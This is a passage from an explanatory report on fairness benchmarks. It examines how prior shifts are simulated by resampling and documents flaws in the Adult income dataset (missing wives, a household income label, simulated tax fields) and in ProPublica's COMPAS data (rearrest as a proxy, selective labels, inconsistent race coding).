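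The size of the smallest cell also limits a grid, because a sample with a prevalence of 100% needs as many positives as it has records. Samples of 500 are common in quantification. González and colleagues used them, as did *Quantifying Feature Importance for Online Content Moderation* (2025) and an example for *QuaPy* (2021), a software library that implements the protocol. Adult's test part has 531 high-earning women, just enough to fill a sample of 500, but any two such samples would share about 94% of their members. Averaging over 1,000 of them would remove the noise from random drawing but hardly any of the uncertainty that comes from having only 531 women. COMPAS has 192 white positives, too few for samples of 500 at prevalences above 38% unless some people appear more than once.

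### Shifts found in the data

Splitting by year, as Biswas and Mukherjee did with COMPAS and MEPS, avoids implausible prevalences because the records already contain the shift, but researchers can't choose its size. In COMPAS, recorded prevalence rose steeply in both groups between 2013 and 2014, for reasons that need examination. In MEPS, it changed by less than one percentage point in each group between 2015 and 2016.

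González and colleagues describe similar problems in quantification, where few researchers use dated records. Suitable datasets are rare and expensive to create, often yield too few samples for statistically significant results, and sometimes contain only small shifts. Biswas and Mukherjee get one pair of years from COMPAS and one from MEPS.

An important advantage of a yearly split over resampling is that the features of positives and negatives can change too. Biswas and Mukherjee acknowledge that the changes in COMPAS and MEPS may not be due to prior shifts alone. This makes their results harder to explain, but it also lets a yearly split show whether a method depends on an assumption that fails in practice.

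### Other shifts made from the same datasets

Researchers have constructed other kinds of shift from Adult and COMPAS by selecting records differently. The selection rule determines what stays fixed.

| Type of shift | Records selected by | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Group-conditional prior shift | Label and group | Features, given label and group |
| Covariate shift | Features and group | Chance of a positive label, given features and group |
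| Demographic shift | A demographic attribute | Features and labels, given that attribute |
| Correlation shift, by resampling | Label and group | Features, given label and group |

Rezaei, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Fairness under Covariate Shift*, created a covariate shift in COMPAS. They computed the first principal component of the features and race, which is the weighted sum that captures the most variation. They then drew 40% of the records for the source, favoring people with certain values of this sum, and a separate 40% for the target, favoring other values. Prevalence and error rates may change because this selection can change the mix of people within each cell.

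Weighting is also harder for a covariate shift, because each combination of features needs its own weight. These weights are usually estimated, and Rezaei and colleagues warn that such weights can make results very unstable. A prior shift with two groups needs only four different weights, which can be calculated from the prevalences.

In *Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, Giguere, Metevier and colleagues (2022) changed the proportions of the sexes in Adult and examined fairness between Black and white people. In one test, they reduced the share of the smaller sex from 32% to 15%. They used exact weights to evaluate the classifiers, but treated the dataset as the whole population, so the same person could be in both training and evaluation. This was reasonable for checking whether an algorithm keeps a statistical guarantee about a known population, but it would not show how well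 a classifier works on people outside the dataset.

Roh, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Fair Training under Correlation Shifts*, studied changes in the correlation between label and group, using gender as the group in both Adult and COMPAS. They changed it in three ways:

- They resampled within each combination of label and group. This is stratified resampling under another name. In one test on COMPAS, they halved the difference in prevalence between the groups.
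- In synthetic data, they changed people's recorded group while keeping the distribution of features and labels. This can change the features of positives in each group, so it is generally not a prior shift.
- They trained on Adult and tested on newer census data from the 2010s. As with a yearly split, the features changed as well.

### What a resampled shift cannot test

Asiaee and Aryan's theorem on equalized odds requires the features of positives and negatives in each group to keep the same distribution. Stratified resampling guarantees this by drawing at random within each combination of group and label. The test result therefore follows from how the researcher built the target, so even if equalized odds survives resampling many times, that is not evidence that it survives real changes in prevalence.

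Asiaee and Aryan's own check has the same limit. The violation stayed at about 3 percentage points at every prevalence they tried, but they used synthetic data whose features they had generated from fixed distributions.

Such a test can still reveal mistakes. If the true positive rate moves by much more than sampling error allows, the code probably has a fault, such as a cutoff that changes unintentionally or a draw that isn't random. The test also shows how large sampling error is at a realistic sample size. Giguere and colleagues present control over the shift as an advantage because any failure must then come from the algorithm rather than a violated assumption, but this control also means that the test never checks whether the assumption holds.

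The circularity extends to methods that first estimate the target's prevalence. A standard one measures a classifier's true and false positive rates on the source and its acceptance rate on the target, and then solves the acceptance formula for prevalence:

π = (acceptance rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

With a true positive rate of 70% and a false positive rate of 20%, an acceptance rate of 45% implies a prevalence of 50%. *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (2021) cites proofs that this method and some others are unbiased under prior shift. But if the true positive rate has fallen to 60%, a target with 50% positives has an acceptance rate of 40%, and the same calculation gives a prevalence of 40%. Resampling can't produce this failure because it keeps the true positive rate at 70%, apart from chance variation. González and colleagues also simulated other kinds of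 shift and found that many methods that handle prior shift well did not necessarily handle the others.

The condition can fail in practice, for example when biologists count plankton. They often group many species into one class, and that class may become more common because a single species has multiplied. The typical features of the class then change too.

The same could happen with people. Suppose a group of 1,000 has 300 positives, split equally between two kinds, and a classifier finds 90% of the first kind and 50% of the second, or 70% overall. If 200 negatives then become positives of the second kind, prevalence rises to 50%, but the true positive rate falls to 62%. If nothing changes in the other group, a classifier that satisfied equalized odds now has a gap of 8 percentage points in true positive rate. To simulate this, a researcher would have to oversample one kind of positive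 instead of sampling at random within the cell.

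## What is wrong with Adult's sample and its income label?

Adult has problems with both who is in each cell and what the label measures. Stratified resampling fixes neither, because it changes only how many records a researcher draws from each cell.

### Tracing the records to their source

Adult's documentation gives the source only as the "1994 Census database", which could mean any of several Census Bureau products. Ding and colleagues found a clue in the documentation of a larger dataset that Kohavi also helped create, and it led them to the annual supplement of the Current Population Survey. IPUMS, a project in Minnesota that distributes census records to researchers, offers more than 400 variables from the 1994 supplement. Adult has 15 columns, counting the label, and its documentation doesn't link them to the survey's variable names. Ding and colleagues therefore matched the columns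 one at a time:

1. They searched IPUMS by keyword for variables that might correspond to the column.
2. They worked out by hand how each candidate's codes translated into Adult's codes.
3. For every row of Adult, they looked for the most similar person in the survey, using the new candidate and all columns matched so far.
4. They accepted the candidate only if every row had an exact match.

Thirteen of the 15 columns matched exactly. Native country came very close, but only if people from Russia and Guyana were counted as "unknown", and Ding and colleagues could not find out why. The survey weight had no exact match. When they applied Adult's inclusion rules to the survey as far as they could, they got 49,531 rows, 689 more than Adult has, probably because one of the rules uses the weight. With so many exact matches, the survey is almost certainly Adult's source. Since the supplement asks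 about the previous calendar year, Adult's incomes are from 1993.

### A threshold that few women reach

Adult's $50,000 threshold is high, since the median US income at the time was $26,000. Ding and colleagues put it at the 76th percentile of individual income overall, the 88th among Black people and the 89th among women. These percentiles match Adult itself, where 76.1% of all people and 89.1% of women had incomes of $50,000 or less, so they seem to describe the people in the dataset, who all work, rather than all US adults.

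A program that always predicts an income of $50,000 or less would thus be correct for 89% of the women. Ding and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a simple standard classifier, and found that it was more accurate for women and for Black people than overall. The table compares the regression with the program above. The figure for men follows from the other two.

| | Always predicting "no" | Logistic regression | Gain in points |
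|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 76% | 85% | 9 |
| Women | 89% | 92.7% | 4 |
| Men | 70% | about 81% | about 12 |
| Black people | 88% | 91.4% | 3 |

Ding and colleagues call the classifier's higher accuracy on women untypical, because classifiers often do worse on historically disadvantaged groups. The gains show that the classifier learned less about women than about men, but a researcher who compared only accuracy would conclude that it favors women.

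### What happens when the threshold moves

Unlike Adult, the reconstruction includes the amount of each person's income, so Ding and colleagues could create versions of the dataset with thresholds from $6,000 to about $70,000. For each version, they trained a gradient boosted decision tree, a classifier that combines many small decision trees, on 32,094 records and tested it on 13,755. Its accuracy and the differences between men and women in acceptance rate and true positive rate all varied substantially with the threshold.

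They then applied three methods for achieving demographic parity. One transforms the features before training, one constrains the classifier during training, and one adjusts each group's cutoff afterwards. Enforcing parity reduced accuracy much more at income thresholds near $25,000 than near $50,000. With the method that constrains the classifier during training, the gap in true positive rates between groups rose steadily with the threshold. At high thresholds, so few people were positive that uncertainty in the true positive rates made the methods hard to compare. Ding and colleagues also used the last two methods to equalize true positive rates instead, and the results were very similar.

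Parity probably reduces accuracy more when the income threshold is near the median, because the minimum error it imposes grows with the difference between the shares of men and women who earn above the threshold. At $50,000, that difference is 19.5 percentage points. If the logarithms of men's and women's incomes followed normal distributions with equal spread, the difference would peak at about 28 points, at a threshold between the two medians. Testing a method only at $50,000 is therefore an easier test than one near the middle of the income distribution.

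Ding and colleagues chose the settings for the decision trees and for the method that transforms the features at the $50,000 threshold, then kept them for every other threshold. This is a weakness of the experiment, because some of the decline at other thresholds may come from settings that no longer fit. It can't explain why the sampling error grows at high thresholds, because that error depends only on the number of positives.

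Moving the income threshold changes prevalence but doesn't create a prior shift. A researcher could raise prevalence among women from 11% to 20% by lowering the threshold or by resampling. Lowering the threshold adds women with moderate incomes to the positives, and their jobs and education differ from those of the women above $50,000. Resampling keeps the same high-earning women and leaves out some of the others. The theorem that equalized odds still holds after a prior shift applies only to the resampled data, so the change in the true positive rate gap when the threshold moved doesn't contradict it.

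### Who was left out

Barry Becker extracted what the documentation calls "reasonably clean records". According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Adult* (1996) page, he kept people who met four conditions:

- They were older than 16.
- They had an adjusted gross income above $100.
- Their survey weight was above 1.
- They worked at least one hour a week.

The last condition excludes retired people, homemakers and the unemployed, so Adult describes workers rather than adults in general. It leaves out people who lose a job or stop working to care for a child, although such events are an obvious way for a group's income to change.

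The income condition uses adjusted gross income, which is roughly a person's taxable income from all sources minus certain deductions, such as pension contributions. The survey didn't ask people for this figure. As IPUMS CPS explains, the Census Bureau calculated it with a tax model, a program that simulates tax returns from the survey answers and other sources. Married couples can file one return together, and the way the Bureau recorded joint returns may have distorted the whole dataset.

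### The missing wives

Adult contains about 19,700 people recorded as husbands but only about 2,300 recorded as wives. A household survey should find roughly equal numbers of each. The gap of about 17,400 is larger than the total number of women in Adult. Some wives had no paid work and failed the condition on hours, but most married women in the US had jobs by the 1990s, so this can explain only part of the gap.

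The joint tax return is the most likely explanation. In *Methods and Assumptions of the CPS ASEC Tax Model*, a Census Bureau working paper, Lin (2022) reports that the model used before 2004 treated married people as joint filers and calculated adjusted gross income from the incomes of the filing unit, which for a married couple means both spouses. According to the IPUMS CPS page for *UH_AGI_A1*, the income field for 1992 to 2010, the field covers all persons but the "value is from tax filing unit head". If the survey file recorded a couple's income under the husband and zero under the wife, Becker's income condition would have removed her even if she earned a good salary.

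The reconstruction supports this by elimination. Ding and colleagues applied nearly the same conditions to the original survey and found only 689 more people than Adult has, so the survey weight or a copying error can account for at most 689 of the missing wives. The age condition removes hardly any wives, and the hours condition removes only those without paid work. Only the income condition could have removed thousands of working wives.

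No source settles this, however. The IPUMS wording could also mean that the Bureau copied the head's value to every member of the unit, in which case the wives would have passed. Lin writes that the current model attaches its results to the main filer, who is the survey's reference person if that person is one of the spouses, but doesn't say how the older model did this. The small number of wives in Adult fits the first reading much better.

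About 60% of the men in Adult are husbands, but only 14% of the women are wives. Comparing men with women in Adult therefore largely means comparing married men with unmarried women.

### Whose income is it?

Joint returns also affect the label. According to the original UCI codebook, Kohavi and Becker made the label by splitting a variable called "agrossincome" at $50,000. The name suggests adjusted gross income, which on a joint return would include both spouses' income. If a husband earned $28,000 and his wife $25,000, he would count as earning more than $50,000, and she might not appear in the data at all. An unmarried woman would have to earn the full amount herself. The classifier would also have only the husband's education, occupation and hours from which to predict an income that was partly his wife's.

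*Bias in OLAP Queries*, a 2018 database paper, raised this problem three years before the reconstruction. It presents HypDB, a tool that looks for other variables that might explain a difference between two averages and adjusts for them. In Adult, the adjustment changed the share of people with high incomes from 11% to 23% for women and from 30% to 25% for men. Marital status accounted for most of the change, followed by education. The paper points out that the recorded income could be a household's, and concludes that Adult "should not be used to investigate gender discrimination".

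The adjusted figures show that the raw gap of 19 points, which fairness researchers often try to close, depends heavily on who is married and on where the survey recorded a couple's income. They are not evidence that men and women were paid equally, because HypDB's adjustment can't restore the missing wives and, as the paper acknowledges, Adult doesn't meet the assumptions needed for causal conclusions.

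A resampled target therefore can't represent some plausible prior shifts. If married women's pay rose across the country, more women would have high incomes, but they would mainly be the kind of people Adult lacks. Resampling to raise the prevalence of high incomes among women just gives more weight to the high-earning women already in the data, few of whom can be typical working wives.

### A survey weight used as a feature

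One of Adult's 14 attributes, "fnlwgt", is the survey's final weight, which indicates how many people in the population a respondent stands for, not a characteristic of that person. According to a survey codebook from the DDI Alliance, the Census Bureau starts from each person's probability of selection, adjusts for special sampling situations and for households it failed to interview, and then scales the weights to match known population totals. For Adult, the UCI codebook lists totals by state, by Hispanic origin with age and sex, and by race with age and sex.

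The repository nevertheless lists the weight as a "Feature", and many researchers give it to their classifiers along with age and education. The dataset collection OpenML describes it as a proxy for demographic background, because people with similar characteristics should have similar weights. According to the codebook, that holds only within a state, since each state has its own sample and its own probability of selection. Adult has no column for state, so a classifier can't separate the influence of state on the weight from that of demographic background. The software library TorchUncertainty drops the column because it is not predictive, and Ding and colleagues left it out of their experiments.

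The weight is meant to make the sample represent the US population. The datasheet that Ding, Hardt and colleagues published with their data warns that a sample does this only if researchers apply the weights. The prevalences that researchers usually give for women and men are unweighted, so they describe the rows of a file and would not be estimates for working women and men in the US even if no wives were missing.

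### Flaws in the other columns

Some answers are missing for 3,620 people, or 7.4% of the dataset, mostly on type of employer, occupation and native country. Many researchers delete these people's records. By the codebook's figures, this raises the overall prevalence of high incomes from 23.9% to 24.8%, which implies that only about 13% of those deleted had high incomes. The change is small, but papers that treat missing values differently start from different prevalences before they apply any shift.

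Capital gains, the profits from selling assets such as shares, have a more serious problem. According to IPUMS CPS's *CAPGAIN* page, these also come from the tax model, not from survey answers. Lin reports that the older model used tax statistics to find what proportion of filers at each income level had gains or losses, chose filers at random to match those proportions, and multiplied their income by the typical ratio of gains to income at that level. It then included the gains in adjusted gross income.

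A classifier that predicts high income from capital gains is therefore partly reversing the Bureau's simulation. The recorded gains are at least partly a randomized function of the outcome, rather than independent information about a person's wealth. If the label does come from adjusted gross income, gains depend on other income and also add to the total that determines the label. The file also caps gains because the field has only five digits, and it may record a couple's gains under one spouse.

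The categories are dated as well. Race has five values, including "Amer-Indian-Eskimo" and "Other", and each person can have only one. The countries of birth include Yugoslavia, "Hong" and an unexplained "South". These codes make Adult difficult to combine with newer data without matching old categories to new ones by hand.

Two further columns reveal sex even when a researcher removes the sex column. The relationship column contains the values "Husband" and "Wife", which identify the sex of about 22,000 people, or 45% of the dataset. Marital status is almost as informative, because about 90% of those recorded as a husband or wife are men. In a balanced sample of couples, being married would give no hint of a person's sex. To remove information about sex from Adult, a method therefore has to remove much of the information about marriage too, which would be unnecessary if the sample included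 the missing wives.

### Language models that already know Adult

Adult has been on the internet since the 1990s, so large language models have probably seen it in training. In *Elephants Never Forget*, Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024) tested how much of it these models can reproduce. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could continue the file word for word from its first rows, but when given rows from a random place in the file, they failed to produce the next one. Four open models, including Llama 3.1 405B, showed the same pattern, while the small OLMo 7B failed both tests. GPT-4 could, however, reproduce random rows of several smaller datasets.

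The first rows of Adult often appear in tutorials, which may be why models have memorized them. A model that fails to reproduce random rows may still have stored them, since a different prompt might bring them out. An earlier paper with the same main title, *Elephants Never Forget* (2024), used GPT-3.5 to generate new Adult records. None was an exact copy, because the survey weight takes so many values. On average, a generated record shared 13.3 of its 15 values with the closest real one, but a typical real record shares 12.7 with its closest match elsewhere in the file. The model had apparently learned general patterns in Adult rather than individual records.

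Bordt and colleagues tested whether this familiarity inflates test results. They gave the models 20 labeled examples and asked them to classify more people, presenting the same task in four formats, each harder to recognize than the last. For comparison, they used ACS Income, a similar dataset built from a 2022 survey too recent for the models to have memorized. The figures are percentages of correct predictions.

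| Format | Adult, GPT-3.5 | Adult, GPT-4 | ACS Income, GPT-3.5 | ACS Income, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 78 | 81 | 78 | 78 |
| Some digits changed | 78 | 81 | 77 | 78 |
| Features renamed, values rounded | 75 | 79 | 77 | 77 |
| Names removed, values standardized | 70 | 63 | 59 | 57 |

The evidence that memorization inflates accuracy on Adult is weak. Renaming and rounding reduced GPT-4's accuracy on five memorized datasets by about 6 points on average, but most of that drop came from two small datasets. On Adult, GPT-4 lost 2 points and GPT-3.5 lost 3, compared with 1 point or less on ACS Income, and each figure has a standard error of about 1 point. Without meaningful names, both models did worse than a program that always predicts "no", so they relied more on general knowledge about jobs and incomes than on the 20 examples.

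Adult is still a poor test for such models under a prior shift. The test assumes that a classifier has learned only from the source data and that the target is unfamiliar. A language model may already have learned how income relates to sex and marriage in the original file, and researchers can't undo that by splitting the data. Bordt and colleagues also note that larger models tend to memorize more, so their results for models from 2024 and earlier probably understate the problem for newer ones.

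### In defense of Adult

Ding and colleagues want researchers to stop relying on Adult, but they describe its origin in a Census Bureau survey as "remarkably positive". The Bureau has decades of experience with surveys, documents its methods and samples housing units by a known procedure. Many other machine learning datasets come from whatever was easy to collect, sometimes without the consent of the people in them. Ding and colleagues add that response rates are high because the law requires people to answer some of the Bureau's surveys, but this doesn't apply to Adult's source, the Current Population Survey, which is voluntary.

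Most of the flaws arose later, when Becker and Kohavi turned the survey into a small file for testing classifiers. They were comparing algorithms' predictions, not studying inequality, so they didn't need a representative sample. Researchers can undo some of their choices because the original survey records are still available. They can use the reconstruction to set a different income threshold, or return to the full survey and select people by their own earnings instead of a simulated tax return. Ding and colleagues built new datasets from a much larger census survey, and Fairlearn's *Adult Census Dataset* page describes these datasets as intended replacements for Adult.

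## What does the COMPAS label measure, and who is missing from the data?

COMPAS refers to both Northpointe's risk score and ProPublica's dataset. ProPublica reported that Northpointe (now Equivant) bases its scores on 137 questions, answered by defendants or from their criminal records, and keeps the exact calculations secret. Most fairness researchers use the dataset to train new classifiers, so their results are usually not evidence about Northpointe's product.

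The *Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions (COMPAS) Datasheet* lists two possible labels for the dataset, the COMPAS score and rearrest. A classifier trained to predict the score imitates Northpointe's tool, while one trained to predict rearrest is an alternative to it.

### How ProPublica built the dataset

For the 11,757 people assessed before trial, ProPublica's reporters added what had happened before and after the assessment:

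1. They downloaded about 80,000 criminal records from the county clerk's website and matched them to the scores by name and date of birth.
2. They looked for the case that had led to each assessment, which had to have an arrest or charge date within 30 days of it. They removed people for whom they found no such case.
3. They counted a person as reoffending if a later offense led to a jail booking.

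Some matches are wrong because officials misspelled names or entered incorrect dates of birth. ProPublica checked 400 random cases and found an error rate of 3.75%, plus or minus 1.8 percentage points. At that rate, about 440 of the 11,757 people have a faulty record, and some may have another person's arrests counted in their history or label.

The charges also come only from Broward County. If police in neighboring Miami-Dade arrest someone from the dataset, that person still counts as not rearrested.

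### Rearrest is a proxy for reoffending

Courts want to know whether a defendant will commit another crime, but no dataset records every crime. Rearrest is therefore a proxy label, a recorded outcome that stands in for one researchers can't observe. It misses people who reoffend without being caught and includes some who committed no new crime. If such errors are more common in one group than another, they distort comparisons between groups.

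For example, two groups of 1,000 people might each contain 500 who reoffend. Police arrest 80% of the reoffenders in group A but 50% in group B. In each group, a classifier flags 70% of reoffenders and 20% of other people, and it flags reoffenders at the same rate whether or not they are arrested.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 500 |
| People with a new arrest | 400 | 250 |
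| False positive rate, judged by reoffending | 20% | 20% |
| False positive rate, judged by rearrest | 28% | 37% |
| Positive predictive value, judged by reoffending | 78% | 78% |
| Positive predictive value, judged by rearrest | 62% | 39% |

The classifier treats both groups alike, but a researcher who has only the arrest records would conclude that it is unfair to group B, because many of the apparent false positives in that group are people who reoffended but were not rearrested. A classifier can also satisfy equalized odds for rearrest while violating it for reoffending.

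The features have the same weakness as the label, since criminal history is largely a record of past arrests. *It's COMPASlicated* (Bao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) quotes Sandra Mayson, a former public defender in New Orleans. In her experience, three past arrests suggested that a white man was really dangerous, but only that a Black man had been living in the city. If police keep watching the same people or neighborhoods, past arrests will predict future ones partly because they predict whom the police will watch. A classifier can then predict rearrest more accurately than it predicts crime.

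### How often does a crime lead to an arrest?

Because police have more discretion over minor offenses than over violent ones, some researchers consider arrests for violent crime a nearly unbiased measure of offending. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) examines this assumption using about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 states recorded between 2007 and 2016, each with one victim and one offender. The records include the offender's race whether or not the police made an arrest. The table gives the share of incidents that led to an arrest.

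| Offense | White offenders | Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Murder and non-negligent manslaughter | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |
| All | 56% | 42% |

White offenders were more likely to be arrested, contrary to what critics of arrest data often assume. Much of the difference comes from where the incidents happened. In Tennessee, the gap for simple assault was 20 percentage points, but Black and white offenders had similar arrest rates within Memphis and within the Nashville area. Police made an arrest in 26% of cases in Memphis, compared with 54% around Nashville. Memphis accounted for 51% of the state's incidents with Black offenders but 5% of those with white offenders.

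Fogliato and colleagues suggest two explanations for low arrest rates in places with many Black offenders. Police may put less effort into crimes with Black victims, or residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them. They couldn't tell from the data which is right. When they adjusted for the circumstances of each crime, the size and even the direction of the estimated effect of the offender's race depended on which incidents they included.

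These figures can't be used to correct the COMPAS label. Florida isn't among the 16 states, and the data leave out unreported crimes, which made up about three in five violent victimizations in 2019. The COMPAS label also covers much more than violence. ProPublica counted 3,251 people with a new arrest of any kind within two years and, in a slightly smaller sample, 736 with a new arrest for a violent crime as the FBI defines it. For drug and traffic offenses, Fogliato and colleagues cite ample evidence that racial minorities face a higher risk of arrest. The COMPAS label may therefore overstate Black defendants' offending for some crimes and understate it for others.

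*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) used the COMPAS data to compare the rearrest rates of Black and white people who were otherwise similar, and found a gap of 12% to 19%, depending on the method. The paper treats this gap as racial bias in the dataset and considers biased arrests the likely cause, though it acknowledges that the evidence isn't conclusive. People with similar records can still differ in ways the dataset doesn't include, such as income or where they live. Without a measure of actual offending, the comparison can't separate the effects of policing from the effects of these differences.

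### People who were not free to reoffend

When a judge detains a defendant, no one can learn whether that person would have reoffended if released. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, call this the selective labels problem, in which past decisions determine whose outcomes researchers can observe.

It is unclear how COMPAS accounts for time in custody. ProPublica excluded time in jail or prison when it analyzed how soon people reoffended. But according to the datasheet, the two years for the two-year label start at the assessment even if the person then goes to jail, so someone who spent most of that time in a cell could count as not rearrested. People in the dataset were free for an average of 623 days, with a standard deviation of 329, so their opportunities to reoffend varied widely. Part of that variation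 arises because ProPublica's records ended on April 1, 2016, between 15 and 39 months after the assessments.

Selective labels affect fairness comparisons when judges detain one group more than another. *An assessment of racial disparities in pretrial decision-making using misclassification models* (2023) estimated how often Virginia judges released defendants who would neither reoffend nor miss court and whom a risk tool recommended for release. The estimates were 60.3% for white defendants and 49.0% for Black defendants. They depend on a statistical model of the missing outcomes, since nobody knows what the detained people would have done.

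Another approach is to calculate limits instead of a single estimate. *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments* (2025) does this for bail judges in New York City, treating the misconduct rate that would result from releasing everyone as unknown. The widest possible limits can be calculated with simple arithmetic. Suppose judges release 70% of group A and 90% of group B, and 20% of those released in each group are arrested again.

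| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 70% | 90% |
| Prevalence if no detained person would have a new arrest | 14% | 18% |
| Prevalence if every detained person would have one | 44% | 28% |

The observed rate is the same in both groups, but the true rate could be higher in either. The uncertainty is greater for the group that judges detain more often.

Researchers often correct for missing people by giving extra weight to similar people whose outcomes they know. De-Arteaga and colleagues explain that this often fails, even if the records contain everything the judges knew, because judges may detain every defendant of a certain kind and leave no similar defendants among those released. They suggest filling in missing labels with the decisions of experts, such as judges, where those experts consistently agree, but this assumes that the experts are right when they agree. Bao and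 colleagues point out that judges also see case details and courtroom behavior that never enter the records.

The COMPAS score may affect who is free to be arrested again. *Predictive Power at What Cost* (Jabri, 2019), a study of pretrial cases in Broward County from 2013 to 2016, suggests that higher scores may lengthen pretrial detention. People with high scores would then spend less time at risk of rearrest, and more of them would look like false positives. If ProPublica's filters removed some detained people, the dataset also has too few people with high scores. This range restriction usually makes a score look less predictive than it is.

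### A follow-up longer than the case

The score mainly informs release before trial, so the relevant period should end when the case does. ProPublica instead followed people for two years, whether or not their case was still open. *It's COMPASlicated* argues in its appendix that the original assessment shouldn't be expected to predict an arrest after the case closes, because the person would then need a new assessment.

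ProPublica chose a two-year window because Northpointe says in its guide that the score predicts new offenses within that time. The label is therefore better for testing the company's claim than for studying pretrial release. ProPublica applied the two-year limit inconsistently, which inflated the recorded rearrest rates.

### One name for several datasets

The sheriff's office recorded each defendant as Black, white, Hispanic, Asian, Native American or other. US federal statistics at the time treated Hispanic as an ethnicity, so a person could be both Hispanic and Black, but a COMPAS record can't show both. The datasheet notes that it is unclear whether defendants reported their own race. Bao and colleagues cite a study of other criminal justice data in which officers recorded race inconsistently for everyone except people they had recorded as Black.

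Researchers simplify these categories further. Simson and colleagues examined 69 publications that used COMPAS and could reconstruct how 59 of them had handled race. They found eight approaches. Thirty-eight publications discarded some groups, 20 merged groups, and only one kept all six categories. Altogether, 53 reduced race to two groups.

The choice changes the difference in prevalence that a fairness method must handle. The figures below come from ProPublica's counts for 7,214 people.

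| Comparison | Prevalence in each group | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Black and white | 51.4% and 39.4% | 12.1 points |
| Black and everyone else | 51.4% and 38.4% | 13.1 points |
| White and everyone else | 39.4% and 48.0% | 8.6 points |

Keeping only Black and white defendants also shrinks the dataset, from 7,214 people to 6,150 in one ProPublica file and from 6,172 to 5,278 in another. The label can differ too, because one column records new arrests within two years and another, "is_recid", has no such limit. Two papers that report results "on COMPAS" may therefore use different people, groups and outcomes.

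### The dispute over Northpointe's score

ProPublica called the score biased mainly because its false positive rate was higher for Black defendants. After adjusting for age, sex, prior crimes and later rearrest, the reporters also found that Black defendants were still 45% more likely to receive a medium or high score.

Northpointe replied that similar proportions of the people flagged in each group went on to reoffend (*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, 2026). Anthony Flores and two other criminal justice researchers separately argued that ProPublica's analysis was statistically faulty. They tested whether the same score meant the same chance of rearrest for Black and white defendants, a standard test for bias in psychology, and found no evidence of racial bias.

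ProPublica's own results partly support these replies. The score ranked defendants by risk about equally well in both groups, and Black defendants had more new arrests than white defendants within every risk category. The score therefore didn't exaggerate Black defendants' risk of rearrest. This is compatible with ProPublica's finding about error rates because rearrest rates differ between the groups.

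The size of the disparity depends on the cutoff. Flagging only high scores, instead of both medium and high scores, lowers the false positive rate from 45% to 16% for Black defendants and from 23% to 5% for white defendants. The gap shrinks in percentage points but grows as a ratio. *It's COMPASlicated* calls such cutoffs arbitrary in its appendix and questions whether any yes-or-no reading suits these tools. In a Kentucky study of a different tool, police rearrested only 26% of people with the highest possible score.

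Both sides also treated rearrest as the truth. Neither analysis can show whether the score is fair as a prediction of reoffending.

### The case against COMPAS as a benchmark

Bao and colleagues conclude that researchers should not use COMPAS as a generic example for testing new fairness methods. They direct this criticism at papers that introduce methods, not at studies of risk assessment.

They also argue that a fairer prediction may not lead to a fairer decision, because judges can ignore it, and some studies suggest that judges do so more often for Black defendants. Local officials also decide what a score means in practice. Across tools, the predicted chance of rearrest for people called "high risk" ranges from 10% to 42%.

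Researchers who don't know this context can even misunderstand which outcome is harmful. Some papers require groups to have equal access to a "positive" prediction, as if a high-risk score were a benefit like a loan. *It's COMPASlicated* reports that one of its authors saw this mistake several times when reviewing papers for leading conferences.

Bao and colleagues partly attribute the use of COMPAS to how computer scientists publish. Researchers may have less than a week to add an experiment during review, which favors free datasets that include race. Papers that leave out COMPAS could also be rejected, so researchers repeat experiments they might otherwise question.

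*Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) roughly takes the position that comparing two algorithms requires only a table with groups and labels, whatever the labels mean. It accepts the criticism of COMPAS but still uses the dataset because it improves on a method that others had tested there, and it presents the results only as a technical comparison. That is reasonable for a narrow claim, such as that one method closes a gap in recorded rearrests better than another. But using data from real defendants adds little to such a claim, and Bao and colleagues recommend well-designed simulations instead.

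Even the technical comparison may not carry over to other data. In *Bias Begins with Data* (2025), Simson, Fabris and colleagues tested seven fairness methods on 136 combinations of datasets and protected attributes. Their ranking of the methods varied considerably, and no method was consistently the best. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) argues, more fundamentally, that a fixed dataset can be used to measure prediction errors but can't show what happens when a court starts using the tool.

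Bao and colleagues do not want researchers to abandon criminal justice data. They encourage researchers to work with criminologists, document datasets, and test whether a method still works when its assumptions are slightly wrong. They mention distribution shift as one way assumptions can fail, so their position allows some shift experiments on COMPAS. Such an experiment would have to examine how flaws in the data affect the method, not just report which method scores best.

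### Practice since 2021

Most researchers who develop fairness methods have not followed this advice. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) uses the version of COMPAS from IBM's AI Fairness 360 toolkit as one of four standard datasets. *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* uses the number of prior offenses as a "relatively fair" basis for estimating each defendant's risk, although that number depends on past policing.

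*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) replaces Adult with Folktables, the newer census data, but keeps COMPAS. One likely reason is that COMPAS has no convenient successor. ProPublica's COMPAS files have not changed since 2017 and still contain the names of the defendants, who never consented to their use.

Some researchers have become more careful with COMPAS. Its datasheet is the kind of documentation Bao and colleagues asked for. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) uses the data to test the validity of Northpointe's score, a purpose closer to ProPublica's original one, and discusses the criticism of the dataset.

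*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), a study of AI-assisted parole decisions, tried to remove the bias from the records. It sampled equal numbers of people from each combination of sex, race and recorded rearrest, then created synthetic profiles in which race and sex were uncorrelated with criminal history and the rearrest rate was the same in every group. The outcome is still rearrest, however, so the procedure can't recover crimes that never led to an arrest or show what detained people would have done if released.

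## Is the rise in reoffending between 2013 and 2014 in COMPAS real?

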